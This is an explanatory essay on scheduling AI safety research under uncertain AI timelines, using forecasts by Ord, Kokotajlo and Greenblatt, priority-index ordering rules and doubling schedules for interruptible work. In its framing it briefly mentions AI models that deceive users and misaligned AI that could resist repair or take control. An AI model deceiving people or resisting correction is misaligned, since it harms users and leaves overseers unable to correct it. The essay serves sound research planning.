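# Allocating AI safety research effort when the deadline is unknown

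## The problem: research that may be cut off before it is finished

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing irreversible harm. It includes developing better methods of training and testing, and trying to understand what happens inside a model. Most of this work will be useful only if it is ready before AI systems become so powerful that people can no longer correct errors in them. Nobody knows when that will be, so people who choose, fund or carry out safety research have to judge a project both by what it would achieve and by whether it would achieve it soon enough.

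Suppose a researcher has two proposals. One takes a year and yields a test for a single known way in which models deceive their users, which would help a little. The other takes five years and, if it works, explains why models deceive. Developers could then train models not to deceive instead of testing for one form of deception after another. Given unlimited time, the five-year project looks better. But if the chance to use the results ends after three years, that project yields nothing, and the researcher would have done better to develop three tests. The choice depends on how likely each ending date is and how much more the explanation is worth than a test.

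### What the deadline stands for

The deadline is the moment after which further safety research can no longer affect the outcome. Several different events could play that part.

One event that could cut off safety research is the arrival of AI that could take control from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Such a system could resist attempts to repair it. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, builds his forecasts around this event. *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and that is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Speaking to Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord called it "the deadline for alignment".

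Another candidate for the deadline is the full automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone it calls the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. After that, AI systems may change faster than people can study them, though people might still leave unfinished research for AI to continue.

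The deadline could also come when developers stop using outside research. A company in a hurry may settle on its training methods and stop reading what others publish, even while its systems can still be corrected. Researchers outside the companies would then have run out of time, while those inside might have another year. None of the forecasts below gives a date for this, and there is little evidence about it. One sign comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This shows what a company withholds rather than whether it uses outside research, but outsiders who cannot see how the newest systems work will find it harder to produce anything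 a developer can use.

These events can fall years apart. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects an AI that can take over AI research to lead quickly to one that outdoes people at nearly everything, because it would build its own successors. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) is less sure, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and a shortage of computing power could still hold back progress after AI has replaced the researchers. Ord also expects a delay after such a system is built. He told Wiblin that an extraordinarily intelligent system fresh from a data centre would resemble a brilliant graduate with no work experience, and might need from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

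Forecasters who model the gap also give a wide range for its length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, simulate the time between an "automated coder" (AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers) and AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. When adjusting the results, Halstead gave equal chances to a cap of two years, five years, ten years or no cap, and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs.

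A more basic objection is that there is no single deadline. An essay in the newsletter Multiplier argues that the decisions that shape the outcome are spread over many years, before and after any milestone, so planners should think of a distribution of important decisions. It gives the example of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who gives even odds to full automation of AI research by March 2031 yet endorsed a rough split in which only 40% of the importance of decisions falls before 2033 and another 40% falls after 2036. The objection is fair, and it means that different projects have different deadlines. A method for training models safely has to arrive before someone trains a dangerous one, whereas work on how to govern very capable AI might matter for years afterwards. But each project still has a last date at which its results could change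 something, and that is enough for the calculations.

### How wide the forecasts are

A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when the deadline, or some stated AI milestone, will come. The table below shows the views three well-known forecasters held in March 2026. The first two come from Ord's Forethought essay and the third from Multiplier. The last column shows what each view implies for a five-year project started that month, if the milestone is the deadline.

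| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Chance that the project is in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the pace of science and technology | Median 2038; 1 in 5 within five years; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | 80% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Most likely year 2028; median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 | A little under 50% |
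| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% within two and a half years; 50% within five | 50% |

The forecasters disagree partly because they use different milestones, and Ord's is harder to reach than Greenblatt's. But each forecaster is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and his most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will have come by then. Ord advises holding "broad timelines" and planning for the whole range. There is a separate dispute about which part of the range deserves the most effort.

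Two quantities describe such a distribution. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that the deadline has not come by time t. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that the deadline comes, given that it has not come yet. If the hazard rate is constant, then S(t) = e^(−ht); if it varies, the integral of the hazard rate from time 0 to t replaces ht.

Ord's summary of Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential term shows how the probability given to a term differs from the chance that the milestone comes in that term if it hasn't come earlier. The summary gives 28% to the term that ends in January 2029, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after, and 24% to everything later. If the milestone hasn't come by January 2029, 72% of the probability remains, so the chance that it comes in the next term is 35/72, or 49%. If it hasn't come by the end of that term either, the chance falls to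 13/37, or 35%, for the term after.

The same happens on Ord's own distribution, but more gently. He gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 20% within five, 50% within about twelve and 90% within a hundred. That works out to an average hazard of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, then 6 to 7% a year until 2038, and under 2% a year after that. If transformative AI has not arrived by the late 2030s, that is some evidence that the methods in use do not lead to it quickly. A planner still waiting in 2040 would have more reason to begin a ten-year project than a planner has today.

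### What a deadline takes off a project's value

The payoff lag of a piece of work is the time from starting it until it first has an effect. It is easy to underestimate because it includes everything that has to happen after the research is done. Ord's example in the Forethought essay is a book. The author has to plan it, win a contract and write it, then wait for the publisher, then wait another year or more until enough people have read it for it to make a difference. Ord estimates the lag at about five years.

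Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. A book that takes five years to pay off therefore has about an 80% chance of being in time, and its expected value is about 80% of what it would be with no deadline. Many people in the field would still conclude that there is no time for books, as Ord himself did for a while after publishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. In general, if the finished work is worth V and pays off after L years, its expected value is V × S(L), where S(L) is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by then. With a constant hazard, Ord's estimate corresponds to a discount of about 4.5% a year.

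The example slightly overstates how much of the book's value remains, because it counts the whole effect as arriving at year five, although people go on reading books for years. If the effect came in five equal parts, at years five to nine, Ord's distribution would leave about 70% of the naive value (assuming a constant hazard between the points he states). The result also depends heavily on whose timelines are used. With Greenblatt's figures, and his milestone as the deadline, the book would retain 50% of its naive value even if its whole effect arrived at year five.

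Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. That seems about right on his numbers. A ten-year lag leaves a project with roughly 57% of its naive value, so it would still beat a quick alternative if it were originally twice as good, but not if it were only 1.5 times as good. His argument relies on the claim that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. When the options are close, a five-year lag is enough to reverse their order.

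Much research can produce partial results, which have some value even if the rest of the programme is never finished. For example, developers can run a test while the theory behind it is still incomplete. A book, by contrast, is close to all-or-nothing work, because half a manuscript helps hardly anyone. If S(t) is the probability that the deadline has not arrived by time t, a programme that produces partial results worth v₁, v₂, … at times t₁, t₂, … has an expected value of v₁S(t₁) + v₂S(t₂) + …, and an early deadline removes only the later terms.

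Suppose the researcher from the beginning has enough useful one-year tests to fill five years, and each is worth 1 if it is ready before the deadline. With no deadline, the five-year project must be worth more than 5 to be the better use of the time. On Ord's distribution, the five tests have an expected value of 4.45. The long project has a 0.8 probability of being finished before the deadline, so it must be worth at least 5.6 to match them. On Greenblatt's figures, the tests have an expected value of 3.47 and the long project must be worth 6.9 to match them.

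The deadline therefore means that deep work must be worth about 11% more to justify choosing it on one view, and 39% more on the other. A researcher who thinks the five-year result would be worth ten tests should still choose it on either view. These calculations leave out the risk that the research fails for reasons unrelated to the deadline, which is often larger for the deeper project.

### Revisions up to December 2026

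Forecasts of the deadline change while people plan around them. In April, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The earlier figure seems inconsistent with the 25% by September 2028 in the table, and he describes his guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable". In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of nearly the same event by the same date at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026), so two informed people differed by a factor of two.

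The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts roughly every quarter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after three months. The August update changed little. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that the company's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI doing AI research is probably most of the reason the faster pace continues. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

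Lifland and colleagues responded within days. Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but all the authors now think it will probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. If that is the deadline, a project due at the end of 2027 is less likely to be in time than Ord thought a five-year book was in March. They also report that the news fitted their earlier model badly. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress to AI. Less than three months before, they had given a speed-up of that size by November a chance of under 4%, even in their most aggressive distribution.

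Others moved their forecasts less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", while reporting that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) rejects the extrapolations altogether. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that benchmark trends overstate the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

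Naam's numbers do not directly contradict METR's, because AI can speed up research a great deal while handling only short pieces of it. But they weaken the inference from a doubled pace of research to full automation, which also requires AI to manage long, messy tasks. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

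It seems reasonable to shift the March distributions earlier, perhaps by a lot, but much less reasonable to narrow them. When Ord spoke to Wiblin in July, before the METR report, his median was still 2038, but even then he said he could not rule out nine months. Mowshowitz draws a conclusion that fits either view: a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

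### A date that policy can move

Governments and companies can also shift the deadline. The AI Futures Project has made its forecasts explicitly conditional since August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates are too early for anyone who expects a deliberate slowdown. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided there was a compelling case for lifting it. If a two-year halt in AI progress began tomorrow and safety work continued, a five-year project would be at risk of being cut off for only three years. On Greenblatt's March figures, its chance of finishing in time would rise from 50% to 69%.

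Work to bring about such a halt competes with the research it would protect for some of the same people and money. But one researcher's choice between two projects hardly changes the date, so the calculations below treat the date's probability distribution as fixed, except in those about a slowdown.

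## Which project to do first: the ordering rule for a random deadline

A researcher with two good projects often plans to do both and has to decide which to do first. The order matters because the deadline may arrive before the second project starts. If the hazard rate is constant, an exact rule gives the best order, and the researcher can apply it with a pocket calculator. Most published forecasts do not have a constant hazard rate, though, and for them the rule can give the wrong order.

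### A constant hazard acts like a discount rate

A project that is worth w and takes a researcher p years has an expected value of w × S(p) if it starts immediately. If the researcher first spends s years on something else, the expected value falls to w × S(s + p).

If the hazard is a constant h, S(p) is e^(−hp), which is also the present value of $1 due in p years at a continuously compounded interest rate of h. Economists have long used this equivalence for human lifetimes. In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965), a consumer weights the satisfaction from spending at each future age by the probability of being alive then. If the consumer also discounts later satisfaction just because it is later, at a rate r, the two weights multiply, so the combined discount rate is h + r.

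Ord's five-year figure again gives a discount rate of about 4.5% a year (h = 0.045), while Greenblatt's gives 13.9% (h = 0.139). A funder who already uses a discount rate should check whether it includes an allowance for AI catastrophe, because if it does, it already contains some of h.

A project can fail for reasons unrelated to the deadline. The team then loses the time it spent but can still go on to the next project. To account for this risk, the planner multiplies the project's value, w, by its chance of success and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. A project worth 24 with a 50% chance of success therefore counts as 12.

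The other complication is that a researcher may be free again well before the work has an effect. Ord's five-year book, for example, might keep its writer busy for only three years. In that case p is three, and the planner reduces w by the chance that the deadline falls in the remaining two years, which is about 9% at Ord's hazard. The book is then a considerably better candidate for going first than if it kept its writer busy for all five years.

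### Deriving the rule by swapping neighbours

Suppose a team has a list of projects and works through them one at a time. Let A and B be neighbours on the list. Write a for the chance that the deadline does not come while the team works on A, which is e^(−hp) with A's duration, and b for the same chance for B. If the deadline has not come when the team reaches this pair, the two orders have these expected values:

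- A first: w_A·a + w_B·ab
- B first: w_B·b + w_A·ab

A should go first if w_A·a(1 − b) is greater than w_B·b(1 − a). Dividing both sides by (1 − a)(1 − b) turns this into

w_A·a/(1 − a) > w_B·b/(1 − b).

Each side now depends on one project only. The swap does not affect the rest of the list, because the pair takes the same total time in either order. Whenever a project with a lower number stands directly before one with a higher number, swapping them improves the list, and the team can go on swapping until the whole list runs from highest to lowest. The rule is therefore to do first the project with the largest

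w·e^(−hp) / (1 − e^(−hp)).

Operations researchers call such a number a priority index. This one is the project's worth, w, multiplied by the odds that the team finishes it before the deadline, a/(1 − a), where a is the probability of finishing in time. It also equals w(a + a² + a³ + …), the expected total worth from doing copies of the same project one after another until the deadline comes. The index ranks projects by worth per year of work, w/p, when the hazard is very low, and puts the shortest projects first, almost regardless of their worth, when the hazard is very high.

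The rule predates concerns about AI. *Scheduling machines subject to unrecoverable failures and other related stochastic sequencing problems* (Agnetis, 2022) explains it with a quiz show. A contestant may answer questions in any order and keeps all winnings so far, but the first wrong answer ends the game. Suppose the contestant has a 20% chance of answering a €10,000 question correctly and an 80% chance of answering a €1,000 question correctly. The €10,000 question has the higher expected prize, €2,000 against €800, but the €1,000 question should come first because trying the other one would probably end the game. The rule ranks questions by an index, the expected prize divided by the chance of a wrong answer, which is 4,000 for the €1,000 question and 2,500 for the €10,000 question.

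Boxma and Forst (1986), in *Minimizing the Expected Weighted Number of Tardy Jobs in Stochastic Flow Shops*, used the same neighbour swap for jobs with due dates and random lengths. If the hazard is constant, there is also no reason to reconsider the order of fixed-length projects after finishing one, since the expected time left before the deadline is the same as it was at the start. *On the minimization of the weighted number of tardy jobs* (1991) extends this result about reordering to a large class of random lengths.

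### A worked example

Project Q takes one year and is worth 2. Project D takes five years and is worth 12. For three hazard rates, the table gives each project's index and the expected total from doing both projects in each order.

| Hazard per year | Index of Q | Index of D | Total, Q first | Total, D first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 (Ord) | 43.8 | 48.0 | 11.09 | 11.13 |
| 0.139 (Greenblatt) | 13.5 | 12.0 | 6.96 | 6.87 |
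| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.81 | 1.08 |

The rule puts project D first at Ord's hazard rate and project Q first at Greenblatt's. The order switches at a hazard rate of about 0.087 a year, which corresponds to a 35% chance that the deadline comes within five years.

The two forecasts are for different milestones, so one person could hold both without contradiction. They would use the higher hazard for a project that only human researchers could finish, and the lower one for a project that remains useful until AI could take control.

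The wrong order loses only 0.3% of the total on Ord's figures and 1.3% on Greenblatt's, because the team does both projects anyway and each order puts one of them at slightly more risk. At a hazard of 0.5, however, doing D first loses 40% of the total. Such a hazard is no longer far-fetched, since the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues for AI that can automate all white-collar work implies a hazard of about 0.4 to 0.9 a year until the end of 2027.

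Errors in estimating the worth of the research probably matter more than the choice between Ord's hazard and Greenblatt's. D should go first only if it is worth at least 5.5 times as much as Q on Ord's figures, or 6.7 times as much on Greenblatt's. The choice of forecast therefore changes the order only if the true ratio lies between those numbers. The ratio in the example is 6, but hardly anyone could say with confidence whether an explanation of deception in models is worth five tests or eight.

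### When the forecast has a peak

The index works because, under a constant hazard, which of two projects should go first doesn't depend on when the team starts them. Few other forecasts have this property. In *There are No Undiscovered Priority Index Sequencing Rules*, Rothkopf and Smith (1984) proved that when tasks cause greater losses the later they finish, a simple index gives the best order only if those losses grow linearly or follow a particular class of exponential functions.

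The expected loss from finishing a research project at time t is w × (1 − S(t)), where w is the project's worth and S(t) is the probability that the deadline has not arrived by t. If the hazard is constant, this loss takes an exponential form. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment over some period, and the whole list of projects fits inside that period, the loss is linear and the best order is by worth per year, highest first. A forecast in which the deadline is most likely around a particular date produces neither form.

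*Dynamic Recomputation Cannot Extend the Optimality-Range of Priority Indices* proves that recalculating the index whenever the hazard changes does not add to the two classes of delay costs for which index rules can produce the best order.

The neighbour swap still works for a single pair. Doing Q first delays D by a year, so D loses its worth if the deadline falls in the sixth year. Doing D first delays Q by five years, so Q loses its worth if the deadline falls in years two through six. The planner multiplies the probability of each loss by the worth at stake and chooses the order with the smaller expected loss.

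Kokotajlo's forecast makes a good test because it has a clear peak. Ord summarizes it by presidential term, and Forethought reports a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years. If the hazard is constant within each period, these figures imply a hazard of about 12% a year until January 2029, 17% a year from then until 2033, 11% a year in the following term and 6% a year after that. The next table shows what these rates imply for a team that starts on the pair of projects at different dates and has learned nothing except that the milestone has not come yet.

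| Start | Chance that D is in time if it goes first | Better first project | Cost of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 50% | Q | 0.2% |
| January 2029 | 46% | Q | 4.5% |
| January 2033 | 61% | Q | 2.4% |
| January 2037 | 73% | D | 0.3% |

In March 2026 the two orders are almost equally good, although the average hazard over the next five years is the same as Greenblatt's. The most dangerous years are still ahead, and doing Q first delays the completion of D further into them. In January 2029 the case for doing Q first is much clearer. A team that did D first would leave Q unfinished through all four of the most dangerous years, whereas doing Q first would delay D by a year that comes after the peak.

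By 2037 the peak is well past and the long project goes first. D's chance of finishing in time has also risen from under a half to almost three quarters, so five-year projects that were too risky in 2029 may be worth starting.

The shape of the hazard also matters under Ord's forecast. With a constant hazard of 0.045, doing D first is better by only 0.3%. But under his full distribution, the hazard nearly doubles after the first three years, which increases the loss from delaying D and raises the advantage of doing it first to 1.7%.

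With more than two projects, swapping neighbours can lead to a list that no single swap improves but that still isn't the best. A planner then has to compare whole lists. Ten projects have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can check quickly, so a peaked forecast is a practical obstacle only for very long lists.

### When the planner mixes several forecasts

A planner who does not know which forecaster to trust can average their distributions. Ord suggests doing this with the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave in 2023 for AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs. Even if every forecaster assumes a constant hazard, the hazard of the averaged distribution falls over time, because each year without the deadline is evidence for the forecasters who expected it late.

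A planner who gives even odds to a hazard of 0.5 and to Ord's 0.045 starts with an average hazard of 0.27. After two years without a deadline, the planner gives the higher hazard only a 29% chance of being right, and the average falls to 0.18. After five years those figures are 9% and 0.087, and after ten years they are 1% and 0.049.

This planner should put Q first for the first six and a half years and D first after that. With a constant hazard, the two projects are level at 0.087, and the mixture's instantaneous hazard falls to that level after five years. Q stays first for another year and a half because the faster forecast still has a small chance of being right, and a mistake would lose far more in that case. Putting D first loses 0.73 if the hazard is 0.5, while putting Q first loses only 0.04 if it is 0.045. Q should therefore go first as long as the planner gives the faster forecast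 at least about a 5% chance.

This is a fairly strong argument for starting with quick work when the long project is only slightly better, but it weakens rapidly as the long project becomes more valuable. If D were worth 20 instead of 12, the planner should do Q first only if the faster forecast had at least a 40% chance of being right.

### Projects of uncertain length

Research projects don't have fixed durations, and this can change the order more than the forecast does. In *A Renewal Decision Problem*, Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1976) mainly asked how to keep a machine supplied with spare parts at the lowest cost. The 1978 journal version uses the example of a car that needs a new battery each time the old one fails. In a remark, they apply the same mathematics to a list of jobs that must be done within a limited time.

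If each job's length follows an exponential distribution, so that the chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long the work has gone on, the best plan is always to choose the job with the largest worth divided by expected length. The proof replaces the reward for finishing with a wage. A job that has a chance λ per year of being finished and pays C on completion earns a worker λC per year on average, which is the job's worth divided by its expected length. Paying that amount as a wage leaves expected earnings unchanged, and someone who will work until the deadline in any case should take the best-paid job available.

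Derman and colleagues note that the rule holds for a deadline with any probability distribution, because the argument never uses the time remaining. Neither a peak in the forecast nor the disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt changes the order. Q's value is 2 per expected year of work and D's is 2.4, so if both have exponential lengths, with means of one and five years, D goes first under every forecast. Even at a hazard of 0.5, the expected total is 3.81 with D first and 3.62 with Q first. With fixed lengths at the same hazard, putting D first was worse by a wide margin.

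If two projects are equally valuable and have the same mean length, the one whose length varies more should go first, because it has a better chance of finishing early. For example, a project with an exponentially distributed length and a mean of five years has an 18% chance of succeeding within the first year, while a project that always takes five years has none. Boxma and Forst's theorem for a constant hazard covers the cases in between. The planner replaces e^(−hp) in the index with its average over the possible lengths, and for a given mean length, more spread always raises that average. In one of their examples, with a hazard of 1 per year, a job of random length goes ahead of an equally valuable job that takes exactly one year, even if the random job takes up to 1.7 years on average.

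Pinedo (1983), in *Stochastic Scheduling with Release Dates and Due Dates*, found more generally that exponential lengths allow simple policies in problems that had no known fast method when lengths were fixed. But assuming exponential lengths suits some research much better than other research. A search for the right idea may well be no nearer its end after four years than after one, whereas the work left in building a large set of tests shrinks steadily, and the first half has to be done before the second.

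A planner deciding whether to start with a long project should therefore estimate its chance of finishing in the first year or two, as well as its average length. Many projects overrun. If the uncertainty about a project's length comes mostly from possible delays past the planned date, its average length is longer than planned, and the planner should use that longer average.

### Choosing which projects to attempt

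Everything so far assumes that the team will do the whole list if it has time. Often it cannot, because a funder will pay for only some of the projects. Agnetis notes that picking the top few projects by index can then do arbitrarily badly compared with the best choice. On Greenblatt's figures, Q has a higher index than D, 13.5 against 12.0, but if the team may do only one of them, Q has an expected value of 1.74 and D has one of 6. Q has the higher index because a short project soon frees the team for the next one, which doesn't help when the team may do only one project.

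*The Unreliable Job Selection and Sequencing Problem* (Agnetis, Leus and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder version in which each project has its own cost, which the planner pays whether or not the project finishes in time. Ordering the chosen projects by the index is still easy, but choosing them is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is both exact and fast for every long list. *Job selection and sequencing on a single machine in a random environment* (1993) had set out a similar problem with start-up costs and a random deadline.

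A natural shortcut is to add projects one at a time, always taking the one that raises expected profit most, and to stop when nothing raises it further. Agnetis and colleagues show that this gives the best selection if all the projects cost the same, or if all have the same chance of surviving to completion. It can fail otherwise. They give an example with three projects that are each worth 1:

| Project | Chance of completion | Cost |
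|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The shortcut starts with project 2, which has the highest profit on its own, and then adds project 1, for an expected profit of 0.103. The best selection is projects 1 and 3, with an expected profit of 0.113. The shortcut misses this selection because project 2 combines badly with the others and the shortcut never removes it.

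The loss in this example is about 9%. A funder with several dozen proposals may still be able to solve the problem despite the hardness result, because Agnetis and colleagues also developed exact methods that solved large cases efficiently in their tests. The funder is more likely to have trouble with the inputs, since nobody can measure the worth of a safety project as precisely as these methods require.

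Dividing projects among several teams working in parallel is a similar problem, and finding the best division is NP-hard even with two teams. A simple procedure is to sort the projects by index and have each team take the next one when the team becomes free. Agnetis and Lidbetter (2019), in *The Largest-Z-ratio-First algorithm is 0.8531-approximate for scheduling unreliable jobs*, proved that this achieves at least 85% of the best possible expected value for any number of teams. In their model each machine breaks down separately, whereas a deadline would stop all the teams at once. The guarantee still holds, because the expected total depends only on each project's own chance of being finished in time.

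Disagreement about timelines matters much more for deciding which projects to fund than for deciding their order. Suppose a funder has already paid for Q and is considering D as a follow-up, which would cost the equivalent of 3 units of worth. On Greenblatt's figures, D adds 5.2 units in expectation, so the funder should pay for it. At a hazard of 0.5, D adds only 0.6 units, so the funder should refuse. This assumes that the funder must commit the whole cost at the start. If the funder could abandon D midway, the expected cost would be lower.

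## Plans that leave something useful whenever they are stopped

The ordering rule needs a hazard rate, and the rates implied by Ord's and Greenblatt's forecasts differ by a factor of three. Computer scientists have studied what a planner can guarantee without a forecast. In their problem, the deadline may come at any time, and the planner wants to have finished something useful by then.

### Contract and interruptible algorithms

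Some computer programs give better answers the longer they run. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) divides them into two classes. A contract algorithm must be given its running time at the start, and if the user stops it sooner, its output may be meaningless. An interruptible algorithm has an answer ready at any moment, which improves with time. A system for medical diagnosis, for example, should be interruptible because a doctor may need its answer early.

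Contract algorithms are usually easier to design and maintain, so engineers would like a general way to convert them into interruptible ones. Many research projects, like Ord's book, resemble contract algorithms because they are worth little if cut short.

### The doubling schedule

Russell and Zilberstein's solution was to run the contract algorithm repeatedly, doubling the time allowed for each run (1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on). When the user interrupts, the system returns the result of the longest run it has finished.

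An interruption is worst just before a run ends, because the system has spent a lot of time on that run and has no result from it yet. The table shows the system's state at those moments.

| Current run (hours) | Ends at hour | Longest finished run just before then | Time elapsed divided by that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.88 |

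A user who interrupts just before hour 15 gets the result of a four-hour run. Someone who had known the stopping time could have made a single run of nearly 15 hours, about 3.75 times as long. At hour 15 the eight-hour run finishes, and the ratio drops to about 1.9. Just before each later run finishes, the ratio peaks closer to 4 but never reaches it, so a system stopped at any time T after its first run has finished a run of at least T/4.

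The worst ratio is called the acceleration ratio, because a computer four times as fast could follow the doubling schedule and do as well as the original computer would if the stopping time were known in advance. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) gives the ratio as a²/(a − 1) when each run is a times as long as the one before. The ratio is 4.5 if each run is three times as long as the last, and also if it is one and a half times as long. Both are worse than doubling, because slower growth wastes more time on repeated runs and faster growth leaves longer gaps between results.

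Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz (2018), in *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving*, credit Zilberstein and colleagues with the proof that no schedule beats 4. A short argument shows why. Suppose a plan guarantees a ratio of r. Let xᵢ be the length of run i and Sᵢ the total length of the first i runs. Just before run i + 1 ends, the elapsed time is Sᵢ₊₁ and the longest finished run is xᵢ, so Sᵢ₊₁ ≤ r·xᵢ. Now let gᵢ = Sᵢ₊₁/Sᵢ, the factor by which the total grows. Because xᵢ = Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁, the condition becomes

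gᵢ ≤ r(1 − 1/gᵢ₋₁).

For any positive g, 1 − 1/g is at most g/4, so gᵢ ≤ (r/4)·gᵢ₋₁. If r is below 4, the growth factor shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with every run and eventually falls below 1. The total time spent would then decrease, which is impossible.

The argument that no plan can guarantee a ratio better than 4 assumes that the deadline may be arbitrarily late. A planner who is certain that the deadline will come by about hour 70 can do slightly better. Runs of 1, 2.5, 5.25, 9.6, 15.3 and 19.9 hours guarantee a ratio of 3.5 until then.

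### What a forecast adds

A planner who insists on the factor of 4 has little room to use a forecast. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, proved that every plan with this guarantee is a doubling schedule, so the planner can only stretch or shrink all the runs together. (They use an idealised version that begins with infinitely many tiny runs, in which a run of length L always ends at time 2L.)

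If the forecast is a single date exactly five years away, the planner scales the runs so that one ends on that date. That run takes 2.5 years, which gives a ratio of 2, and Angelopoulos and Kamali proved that no plan with a guarantee of 4 does better. A planner who accepts a guarantee of 4.5 can make each run three times as long as the one before, instead of twice, and get a ratio of 1.5 on the predicted date.

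This plan does well on the predicted date because it uses every day up to it, but that also makes it extremely fragile. If the deadline comes one day early, the 2.5-year run is unfinished and the longest finished run is only 1.25 years, so the ratio is back to almost 4. Angelopoulos and Kamali propose aiming for an earlier finish. If the planner leaves a fraction p of the time as a buffer, the ratio on the predicted date is 2/(1 − p). A 10% buffer raises it from 2 to 2.22 and protects the plan against a deadline up to six months early.

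With k candidate dates, the best plan has a ratio of at most 2^(2−1/k), whichever date is correct. That is 2.83 for two dates and 3.17 for three, and it approaches 4 as the number of dates grows. This bound is for the worst possible spacing of the dates, so the ratio for real dates may be lower. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was about four years away and Ord's was about twelve. A plan with runs that end after 3, 6 and 12 years has a ratio of 2 if Ord's date is right and 2.67 if Kokotajlo's is.

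When the forecast is a probability distribution, Angelopoulos and colleagues measure a plan by dividing the expected time until the deadline by the expected length of the longest finished run. For the least helpful distribution, the best plan has a ratio of 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. For any deadline T, the longest finished run averages T/(4 ln 2), about 36% of T, across all scalings of the doubling schedule spread evenly over one doubling. At least one scaling must therefore do that well in expectation. In simulations with forecasts concentrated within roughly 5% of a central date, choosing the best of four scalings gave ratios of 2.4 to 2.5.

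A forecast that spreads probability over many dates can also be less sensitive to error than one that names a single date. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that, for the least helpful distribution, a small error in the forecast causes only a small loss.

However, the score is a poor fit for safety research because late deadlines dominate both averages. On Ord's forecast, deadlines after 2038 account for about 90% of the expected waiting time, assuming a constant hazard after that year. A planner who cares most about being ready for an early deadline would want a different measure. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) offers alternatives, including one that averages only over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

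Forecasts also change while the plan is under way. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (Angelopoulos and Simon, 2025) shows how to re-plan at the end of each run without giving up the guarantee. Its theorem covers only predictions that move later, whereas most of the 2026 revisions moved earlier, but its conditions for keeping a guarantee are useful in either case. With a factor of exactly 4, the next run in a doubling plan that is well under way must be twice as long as the last. With a factor of 4.5, it can be 1 to 2.5 times as long. Being able to respond to news seems worth that slightly weaker guarantee.

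### One fixed order for a whole list of jobs

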